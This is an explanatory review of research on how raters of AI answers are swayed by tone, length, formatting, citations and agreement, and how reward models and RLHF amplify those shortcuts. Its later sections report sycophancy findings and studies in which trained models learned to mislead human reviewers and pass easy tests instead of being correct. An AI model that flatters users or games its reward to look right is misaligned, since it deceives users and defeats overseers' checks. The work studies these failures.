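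This method takes little effort and helps identify which easy attribute raters may be using, but it cannot establish cause. The researchers ask whether assertive answers are better or whether good answers just seem more assertive. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that more statistics will not settle such questions, because reversing an arrow in a causal diagram can leave every correlation unchanged.

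The study by Hosking and colleagues also shows how easily a low *a* can mislead. When they used the marked errors to predict the quality scores, refusals had the largest effect and factual errors a much smaller one. But the people marking factual errors missed many of them, which tends to shrink the apparent effect. The instructions also told the first group to rate quality by whatever criteria they thought important, so someone who cared more about a refusal than a factual slip was following the instructions.

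### Adding or removing load

Load experiments test whether reviewers could judge the target if they had the capacity. Load has to be assigned at random, because in ordinary work the busiest hours may also bring the hardest cases. If reviewers are substituting, *a* should fall under load and the extra errors should follow the easy attribute, so that reviewers more often approve polished false claims and perhaps also reject more true ones that are clumsily worded. If the extra errors are unrelated to polish, the load has probably made reviewers guess.

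A drop in accuracy under time pressure does not show whether reviewers substituted an easier check or made some other error. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with sufficient time evaluated the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than people who were short of time. The result supports the idea that load matters, but the scores do not show what the hurried participants relied on. Time pressure was also only part of the difficulty, since participants with sufficient time and no language model still averaged only 44.3% on trustworthiness.

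If load makes no difference, substitution may still be happening, because a reviewer who lacks the expertise will have an *a* near zero with or without a deadline. A deadline may also do no harm to a rheumatologist who recognises a wrong methotrexate dose quickly. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* notes that in reasoning research generally, load and time pressure reduce analytical answers only slightly, so a small experiment could easily miss the effect.

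### Recording what reviewers do

Software can record how long reviewers spend, which sources they open and, for code, whether they run any tests. It is easier to tell from these records that a reviewer skipped a check than that they did one. For example, a reviewer who approves a quotation from an unfamiliar report without opening it has not verified the quotation.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without telling them to look at the references. The students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Across the chatbots, they mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Seeing that an answer had references was not a safe substitute for opening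 them, because *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots' citation rates did not track their accuracy. But the students may have known some answers already, since one question was why leaves change colour in autumn. The logs show that the students rarely checked references, but Ouyang and Narechania did not record whether each verdict was correct, so the number of errors missed as a result is unknown.

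Studies of reading find that raters skip much of the text. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory eye tracker with 24 people who were comparing pairs of AI responses. Their eyes skipped about half the words, although the responses averaged only 58 words. Readers normally skip many short, predictable words, so this is not in itself a sign of carelessness. Participants also spent longer per word on rejected responses, but the labels "chosen" and "rejected" came from the original dataset, not from the participants' own choices.

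In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on screen and had 300 online raters uncover it with the mouse. Raters skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially one they went on to reject. They most often reread the response they eventually chose. Both habits could let an error through, since a wrong dose might be in the last line and raters may reread a favourite more to confirm their choice than to test it.

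Raters who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of ratings. But the study had no gold labels to check the ratings against, and two raters who both judge by fluency will agree whether or not the answer is true.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 online workers through their webcams as they questioned language models and rated the responses. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the response. The researchers had already removed 24 workers after checking how much text they viewed and how well they summarised the conversation, so skimming is probably more common than in the remaining data. A model given the workers' mouse and eye movements predicted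 which response they would prefer 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models given only the text. The researchers did not test whether reading behaviour also reveals who has checked the facts.

Response times are the easiest records to collect, but they are easy to misread. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) found that the time raters took over a comparison depended much more on the length of the text (a typical correlation of .47) than on how much raters agreed (-.08). People may also decide quickly because the choice is easy. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015), 25 people chose how to divide money with someone else. Selfish choices were faster than generous ones (2.8 seconds versus 3.1), but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how strongly each person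 preferred one option, so the faster times were not evidence that selfishness is intuitive.

Discarding the fastest raters is a crude way to remove shortcuts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people rated pairs of 450-word stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. The fastest rater would have needed to read 500 words a minute just to finish both stories, before spending any time on the ratings. Yet leaving that person out changed the results about as much as leaving out one of several much slower raters.

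## What sways people who rate model answers

If raters skip much of the text, something other than a full check must decide many of their ratings. Researchers have looked for it in the comparisons by hired raters that companies use for training, and in votes from arenas, websites where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the answer they prefer. Both sources contain many thousands of judgments but rarely any gold labels. A preference for long answers does little harm if the long ones are just as accurate, but considerable harm if people choose them when they are wrong. So it matters whether a study kept accuracy constant while the easy attribute varied, and few did.

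### Assertive tone

The clearest evidence on tone comes from Hosking and colleagues' experiment with authoritative and cautious answers. The figures below exclude refusals and compare the factual errors crowdworkers marked with those the researchers found in their own sample.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
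| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the answers that sounded authoritative, though the researchers found the most errors there. The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they can hardly have thought they were being asked to judge style. This makes the result better evidence that reviewers substitute style for accuracy than any finding about which answers people like.

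Accuracy varied along with tone, so the comparison depends on the researchers' own labels, and they could see how assertive each answer was while labelling it. They sampled about 60 answers in each of five writing styles, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The widening gap between the two columns is harder to dismiss.

Difficult vocabulary did not mislead people in the same way, though Hosking and colleagues had expected it to. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in simply worded answers (5.1%) as in complex ones (4.4%), while the researchers found more in the simple ones (25.0% against 18.6%). People rated complex answers higher for overall quality (correlation .53). An attribute can therefore improve people's overall impression of an answer without making them miss more of its errors.

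A model can also learn to sound confident without gaining the knowledge to match. In 2023 several groups trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. According to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), crowdworkers often rated the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on more of ChatGPT's answers barely improved the imitators' scores on automatic benchmarks and sometimes lowered them. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style but were less factual. GPT-4 rated them about as generously as the crowdworkers did, so the mistake was not limited to people. Because the study compared whole models, it doesn't show which features of ChatGPT's style swayed the raters.

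### Length and formatting

Length sways human raters less than its reputation suggests. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule that always picks the longer of two answers. In WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 comparisons with human labels, the rule agreed with the raters 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. It did better on two other datasets, but one took its labels from upvotes on a technical forum and the other from an automatic procedure. Length's reputation comes mainly from the training of reward models, which rely on it far more heavily than the WebGPT raters did.

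Arenas provide newer and much larger datasets. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After controlling for which models wrote the two answers, they estimated that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19.0% higher odds of winning when the analysis included only formatting, and 11.0% higher odds once it also included length and vocabulary. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds. Between two otherwise equal answers, 19.0% higher odds means winning about 54% of votes instead of 50%, and 8.3% higher odds means winning about 52%.

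These effects are small on any one vote, but they can determine a model's place on a leaderboard because a model that always writes in the same style gets the same small advantage in thousands of votes.

The estimates also depend on which other features the analysis includes, since long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text. Headings were associated with a 22.3% increase in the odds when Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed them alone, but a 9.1% increase when they included the other formatting features. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the effect of adding a heading.

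Some of the preference for length looks sensible. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% among longer ones, as one would expect if short answers often leave out something useful. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that raters preferred longer answers only until they became repetitive. People also want less text when they ask for a single fact. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which compared models that search the web, found that length counted less than half as much for factual lookups as it did overall (coefficients of 0.156 and 0.334, where zero means no association with votes).

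Bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 7.4% when they voted after a longer conversation. Perhaps people who had read more no longer needed to judge by appearance. But Compar:IA's visitors choose whether to keep talking, and those who do may differ from the rest in what they ask or how much they care about the answer.

Raters may also turn to style when they have no other basis for choosing. *VisionArena* (2024), which collected votes on answers about images, found that style strongly influenced votes on captions, and suggested that users fall back on it when both descriptions are reasonable. Choosing by style does not reduce accuracy when both captions are equally accurate, but an arena vote does not show whether that was the case or the voter failed to notice that one caption was wrong.

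There is little sign that voters have since lost their preference for length. *RSI Arena* (2026) estimates this preference in two rounds of voting and compares the results with the 0.249 published in 2024 by Arena, the best-known English-language site of this kind. The first round gave 0.169, with an interval that includes zero, and the second gave 0.394.

### Style control

Most large arenas now try to remove the influence of style from their rankings. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for the difference in style:

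log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + *g* × (style of A − style of B)

Analysts include one such term for each feature, typically length, headings, lists and bold text. They estimate the strengths and the values of *g* together from the votes, then rank the models by strength alone. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes this as asking what people would prefer if every model had the same style.

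Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. A 60% win rate is a log-odds of 0.41. If *g* for length is 0.25, style control attributes 0.25 of that to length, which is more than half of A's lead. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to winning 54% of votes.

Whether style control should remove the credit A gained from longer answers depends on why voters preferred them. Suppose the question is about methotrexate, and A's answers are longer because they warn that patients should take the drug once a week. Voters who value the warning will tend to choose the longer answer, *g* will rise, and style control will remove credit that A earned by being thorough. The votes could look exactly the same if voters simply liked long answers, in which case the deduction would be right.

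Zilinskas and colleagues raise this objection to their own analysis, which compares answers after allowing for each model's average strength. This controls for strong models writing more, but not for a given model writing more when it has more to contribute. Treating *g* as pure bias assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

Style control also assumes that a feature affects every voter equally on every question. In the French data, bold text raised the odds of winning by 38.9% for requests for advice, but for translations the estimate was −11.8%, with an interval that includes zero. A rough keyword rule sorted the requests, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Style control can also adjust only for features that somebody has counted. If voters reward a confident tone or agreement with their opinions, a model's adjusted score still includes that advantage.

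The adjustment can change a ranking greatly. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted ranking more believable, but they would be relying on their existing opinions of those models.

For better evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that involve no voting. The raw ranking correlated at .717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to .703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to .635. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks with enough models in common, but each drop could be due to chance. They could not match GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, whose rankings changed most, to the Epoch index,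 so those changes remain untested.

Style control has nevertheless been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings with and without it, which seems right, since the gap between them at least shows how much the adjustment matters. To find out which ranking is more accurate, someone would have to vary how answers are presented without changing their content.

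### Agreement with the user

People might also reward an answer for agreeing with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how each feature affected the chance that the crowdworker preferred an answer, holding the other features constant.

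No feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The estimates control for truth only as far as GPT-4 could recognise it in 2023, so part of the effect of agreement may be spurious. Sharma and colleagues also asked people to choose between a correct answer and a well-written one that endorsed the user's mistake. People tended to choose the correct answer, but not reliably.

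A newer analysis from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the size of the problem depends heavily on the dataset. Agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault, so the analysis used an AI grader to judge whether each claim a user made was valid, and then to score how far each answer agreed with it. The grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of human judges about 92% of the time.

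The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favored answers that agreed with the user mostly when the user was right, as careful raters would. Visitors to Chatbot Arena (now Arena) preferred agreement even more strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, leaned slightly the other way. In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally.

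More serious questions did not always make people more careful. As the stakes rose from low to high, the overall preference for agreement fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of the contrast to the roles people played. Chatbot Arena's visitors ask about their own concerns and vote for what they like. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment may have encouraged its annotators to think more explicitly about values. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their questions and the models that answered them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the role.

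People who reward agreement may believe they are rewarding balance. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If so, asking raters to watch for bias might not help much, because an answer that shares their bias will seem unbiased to them.

### Citations

Citations are meant to make an answer easier to check, but they can also reassure people who don't intend to check it. In Search Arena, which collected about 12,000 votes, answers with more citations tended to win (a coefficient of 0.209). Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to judge whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant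 effect.

The researchers conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence people, but they stress that the analysis is correlational. An answer with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons, such as covering more ground. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related topic, and others came close to supporting a claim that the model had stretched slightly, so voters would have had to read them with some care to notice the mismatch. Voters may have paid some attention to where the citations led, since answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, possibly because encyclopedia articles are too broad or out of date for many questions.

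An experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, comes much closer to isolating the effect of citations. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned people to see answers with no citations, one or five. The software added the citations after the chatbot wrote its answer, so the citations could not affect what it claimed. Some participants got links to relevant search results, and others got links to random pages from earlier participants' questions.

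Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five did. Hovering over a link showed where it led, but people did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%).

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that even random citations raised trust, but their results support this only weakly. In the main analysis, including a citation added 0.39 points and making it random subtracted 0.27, so random citations gained only about 0.12 over no citations. The only direct comparison they report found no significant difference between answers with random citations that people had hovered over (7.55) and answers without citations (7.73). They also analysed about 3,000 ratings as if they were independent, although each person had given ten, so all of these differences are less certain than they appear.

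Still, the experiment shows that a relevant citation makes the same answer seem more trustworthy to people who mostly do not look at it. Their trust can be reasonable, since a chatbot that can find a relevant source may well be right more often. But in this experiment the links came from a search for pages about an answer the chatbot had already written, so they were no evidence that it had consulted anything.

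### The conditions of the work

Raters who go by tone or citations may be responding sensibly to the terms of their job. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for marking the errors in a pair of answers, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which works out to less than 2.8 minutes per pair. In that time, workers had to read a prompt and two answers, look for seven kinds of error in each answer, and check any doubtful facts online. People who gave only an overall score received 30 pence a pair, which at the same hourly rate works out to less than a minute and a half.

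Workers paid by the pair also earn less per hour if they stop to look something up, and nobody rewards them for finding an error unless the employer has gold labels to compare with. The researchers used attention checks and accepted only people with perfect approval records on earlier tasks. These precautions keep out people who click at random, but not people who read both answers and trust the more confident one.

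Arena visitors have no quota, but they often lack expertise. They know best what they meant by their questions, which Miroyan and colleagues give as a reason for letting them judge the answers. But many of them asked because they didn't know the answer. Three experts who reviewed 100 of the Search Arena votes agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, excluding ties.

Companies have often judged raters by whether they agree with one another. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who agreed at a high rate, 76%. Anthropic chose people who wrote well, expecting them to judge answers well too, and had an agreement rate of 63%.

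Agreement is reassuring only if raters reach their verdicts independently. If two raters were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, 76% agreement would mean that each picked the better answer about 86% of the time. Raters who use the same shortcut make the same mistakes, and selecting for agreement could even favour the shortcut, since people agree more easily about tone than about truth. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed much less about factual errors than about whether the model had refused to answer (0.64 against 0.94 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement). Lodoen and Orchard also mention selecting annotators who agree with experts, which at least ties the standard to people who should know the answer.

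None of the studies described here can establish that low pay or short deadlines cause shallow rating, because none randomly assigned raters to different pay, deadlines or subjects. The experiments with memory load and deadlines make it likely that time pressure does some harm, but more time would not help much if a rater sees no reason to doubt a confident answer.

### Ratings that may not reflect a preference

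The explanations so far assume that raters have, or could form, a view about which answer is better, and that tone or length gets in the way. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this is always true. They distinguish raters who hold no opinion from raters who form one on the spot, drawing on sixty years of survey research in which people without an opinion often answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

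One of Ghafouri and colleagues' two datasets, PRISM, included cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once. In one exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the AI greeted them and offered to help. The same annotator scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which repeated scores differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 57% of them to the annotator having no real opinion. They thought another 32% reflected opinions formed while rating, such as whether a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' interpretation of each one.

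In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a more technical version. This resembles the effect of tone, since ratings differed with the wording even though the danger was the same.

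Annotators' inconsistency in PluriHarms went mostly in one direction, so it did not average out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. A company training a model to refuse harmful requests could therefore get a noticeably different model depending on whose ratings it kept. Screening people in advance would not solve this, because annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of their inconsistency.

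Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and the subject, and random clicking would not produce that pattern. They also argue that a better statistical model could average over people who waver between two reasonable views, but could not extract a view from people who have none.

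The results do not show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who gives every request a score of 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who stays near the top of the scale has little room to vary, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale itself. Removing annotators at random would also overturn some close votes, and the significance of the 18.6% depends on how many. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

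Their argument is much stronger for questions of value, such as how harmful a request is or whether a reply strikes the right tone, than for questions of fact. A rater who approves the daily dose of methotrexate on Monday and rejects it on Thursday may have no settled opinion about it, but the approval was still a mistake.

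## How training turns raters' shortcuts into model behaviour

A reviewer at the clinic who mistakenly approves a daily dose of methotrexate can harm one patient, but a rater who makes the same mistake while comparing answers for training can affect the reward model and, through it, the answers that many patients see. An attribute that is easy to check can gain weight when the reward model learns from the ratings, and again when the AI model is trained to score well on the reward model.

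### From the raters to the reward model

Reward models usually use the same Bradley–Terry formula that arenas use to rank models, but they score individual answers, not whole models. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices as closely as possible. Over thousands of comparisons, careless mistakes largely cancel out, but the reward model can learn a shortcut that many raters share.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that a reward model that fits the raters perfectly scores answers endorsing a user's false belief higher, on average, than answers correcting it if and only if the raters lean towards endorsement. They measure this lean only on pairs in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. It is an average of log-odds, so near-unanimous verdicts count for more than narrow ones. Raters could therefore prefer the endorsing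 answer in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction, if they rejected a few endorsements almost unanimously. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the lean is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the false belief themselves. That would fit the strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's visitors, but nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

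Real reward models fit raters' choices imperfectly and tend to exaggerate easy attributes. In the WebGPT dataset, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. But when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on those comparisons and had it score eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated at .72 with length. The model learned little from most of the comparisons, and in most of those it learned easily, the longer answer had won. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation with length vanished, but accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that the original model had relied mostly on length.

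*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares people and reward models on the same pairs of answers, in which one version had extra length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated at -0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so the reward models favoured features that people slightly disfavoured. Flattery was an exception, which the reward models favoured about as much as people did. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% after adding training pairs in which the padded or flattering version loses. Like style control, this remedy works only for features that someone has already identified.

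### Picking the best of sixteen answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that answers vary in truth and in polish, that the two are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). Suppose also that the reward model has learned the raters' weights exactly:

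score = .8 × truth + .6 × polish

The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the score is also standard normal. The highest of 16 such scores averages about 1.77. An answer's expected truth is 0.8 times its score and its expected polish is 0.6 times its score, so the highest-scoring answer averages 1.41 standard deviations above the mean in truth and 1.06 in polish.

Now suppose the raters were under load, with weights of .3 for truth and .95 for polish. The table shows the gains from selection in each case, with 16 answers and with 1,000.

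| Weights on truth and polish | Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in truth | Gain in polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .8 and .6 | 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| .3 and .95 | 16 | 1.76 | .53 | 1.68 |
| .8 and .6 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.94 |
| .3 and .95 | 1,000 | 3.23 | .98 | 3.09 |

A developer who watches only the score sees almost the same improvement whether the raters were hurried or careful. But a model trained on hurried raters' judgments picks less truthful answers from 1,000 candidates than a model trained on careful raters' judgments picks from 16.

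Real reward optimisation seems to behave like this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) liken it to choosing among normally distributed draws with noisy comparisons. In their theory, the gain is limited to roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons or of the permitted distance from the original model, whichever is smaller. The rule closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. But their labels came from the reward they wanted to maximise, so extra comparisons brought the reward model closer to the target. If raters judged by polish, extra comparisons would only make the reward model better at predicting judgments of polish.

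In the example, answers become more truthful even under load, because truth still has some weight and polish does not come at its expense. But selection can also make answers worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a reward that puts 60% of its weight on whether an output is acceptable and 40% on a spurious feature. The paper shows that this reward can look sound on ordinary outputs while giving its highest score to a rare, poor one. Strong optimisation then concentrates on that output.

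Errors in ranking the top-scoring answers matter most. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward that ranks only the best tenth or so of answers correctly can still guide training almost as well as a perfect one. This is a problem when raters are hurried, because they probably find it hardest to choose between two answers that both look excellent.

Shapira and colleagues tested how selection affects real models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger sets increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others. The same procedure can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on which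 answers score higher.

### Why training goes further than selection

Selecting the best of 16 drafts can only return an answer that the model already writes. If a chatbot has never learned that methotrexate is a weekly drug for arthritis, all 16 may give a daily dose, and the reward model will pick the best-written one. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and over many rounds it can make a kind of answer common that would almost never have appeared among 16 drafts. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the change carries over to later questions.

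Polish is often cheaper to improve in this way than truth. A confident tone that a model picks up from questions about gardening also works for questions about medicines, but a fact about roses does not help with a dose. A simple model shows the consequence. Suppose training improves truth by *x* and polish by *y*, that each further improvement costs more than the last, and that truth costs four times as much as polish. Training then maximises

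.8*x* + .6*y* − 2*x*² − ½*y*²

which gives *x* = .2 and *y* = .6. Polish improves three times as much as truth, even though the raters gave truth more weight. With the weights of raters under load, *x* is .075 and *y* is .95, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. (The costs are invented. If truth and polish cost the same, training would improve them in the same proportions as selection did.)

Training can even make a model's answers less truthful if polish comes at the expense of truth. If raters prefer confident answers, a model will score lower when it rightly expresses uncertainty, and training will discourage it from doing so.

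Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. After training on WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On questions from a technical forum, 53% remained, so length explained less of the gain there. They then replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that rewarded only length. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on human ratings. The judges may also have favoured longer answers, but that would not be evidence that the human ratings were more useful.

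Developers commonly penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, in its reinforcement learning experiments, this penalty did not measurably improve the true reward a model could reach at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of over-optimisation in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more heavily on length.

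### Reviewers before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested how RLHF affects the people who review a model's work. They compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with gold labels.

For the first task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about long passages. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, so reading a whole passage in that time would have required a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute. The gold labels came from panels of three to five people who had no time limit.

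For the second task, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the gold-standard tests, an average of 34 per problem. In both tasks, reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether they were judging the model before or after training.

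For the questions, the researchers used one reward that imitated people's earlier judgments of similar answers and arguments, and another based on Chatbot Arena votes. They didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they first watched how reviewers worked. Reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the official set, meaning the two that the model's programs passed most often before training.

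Reviewers were asked to judge whether a program was correct, but their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether it passed two easy tests (.59) than with whether it was actually correct (.49). The easy test results correlated with reviewers' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (.63).

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
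|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The rate of false approvals rose by about 24 percentage points on questions and 18.3 on programs. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward, reviewers of the trained model did worse than chance.

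Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after it was trained as before. On questions, they used the full three minutes both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most reviewers made more errors after training (between 71% and 90%, depending on the reward), so the result did not come from a few gullible people. In general, the trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more coherent and looked better supported, and their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass a few simple tests.

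### A dispute over the question-answering results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* On the question-answering task, the reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument. Without the passage, it had no way to check the answer. The language model received only the beginning of each passage during training. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient.

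In these conditions the model could do little more than guess and argue well. When the critics reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but with a newer model that reasoned step by step. They also gave the full passage to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains much of the improvement, but the newer model or its step-by-step reasoning also had an effect.

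A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source.

The reply has some merit, because a rater who never opens the source is in the same position as that reward model. But the paper presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either restriction, and most developers would consider a reward model that cannot see the evidence faulty. In terms of the selection example, the experiment set the weight on truth close to zero, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. The experiment provides good evidence of what happens at that extreme but little evidence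 of how often ordinary RLHF reaches it.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so we do not know whether reviewers would catch more or fewer of the errors that remained after the critics' corrected training. A model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become harder to spot. The false approval rate would then rise, but fewer wrong answers might still reach users.

The programming result has held up better. The original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

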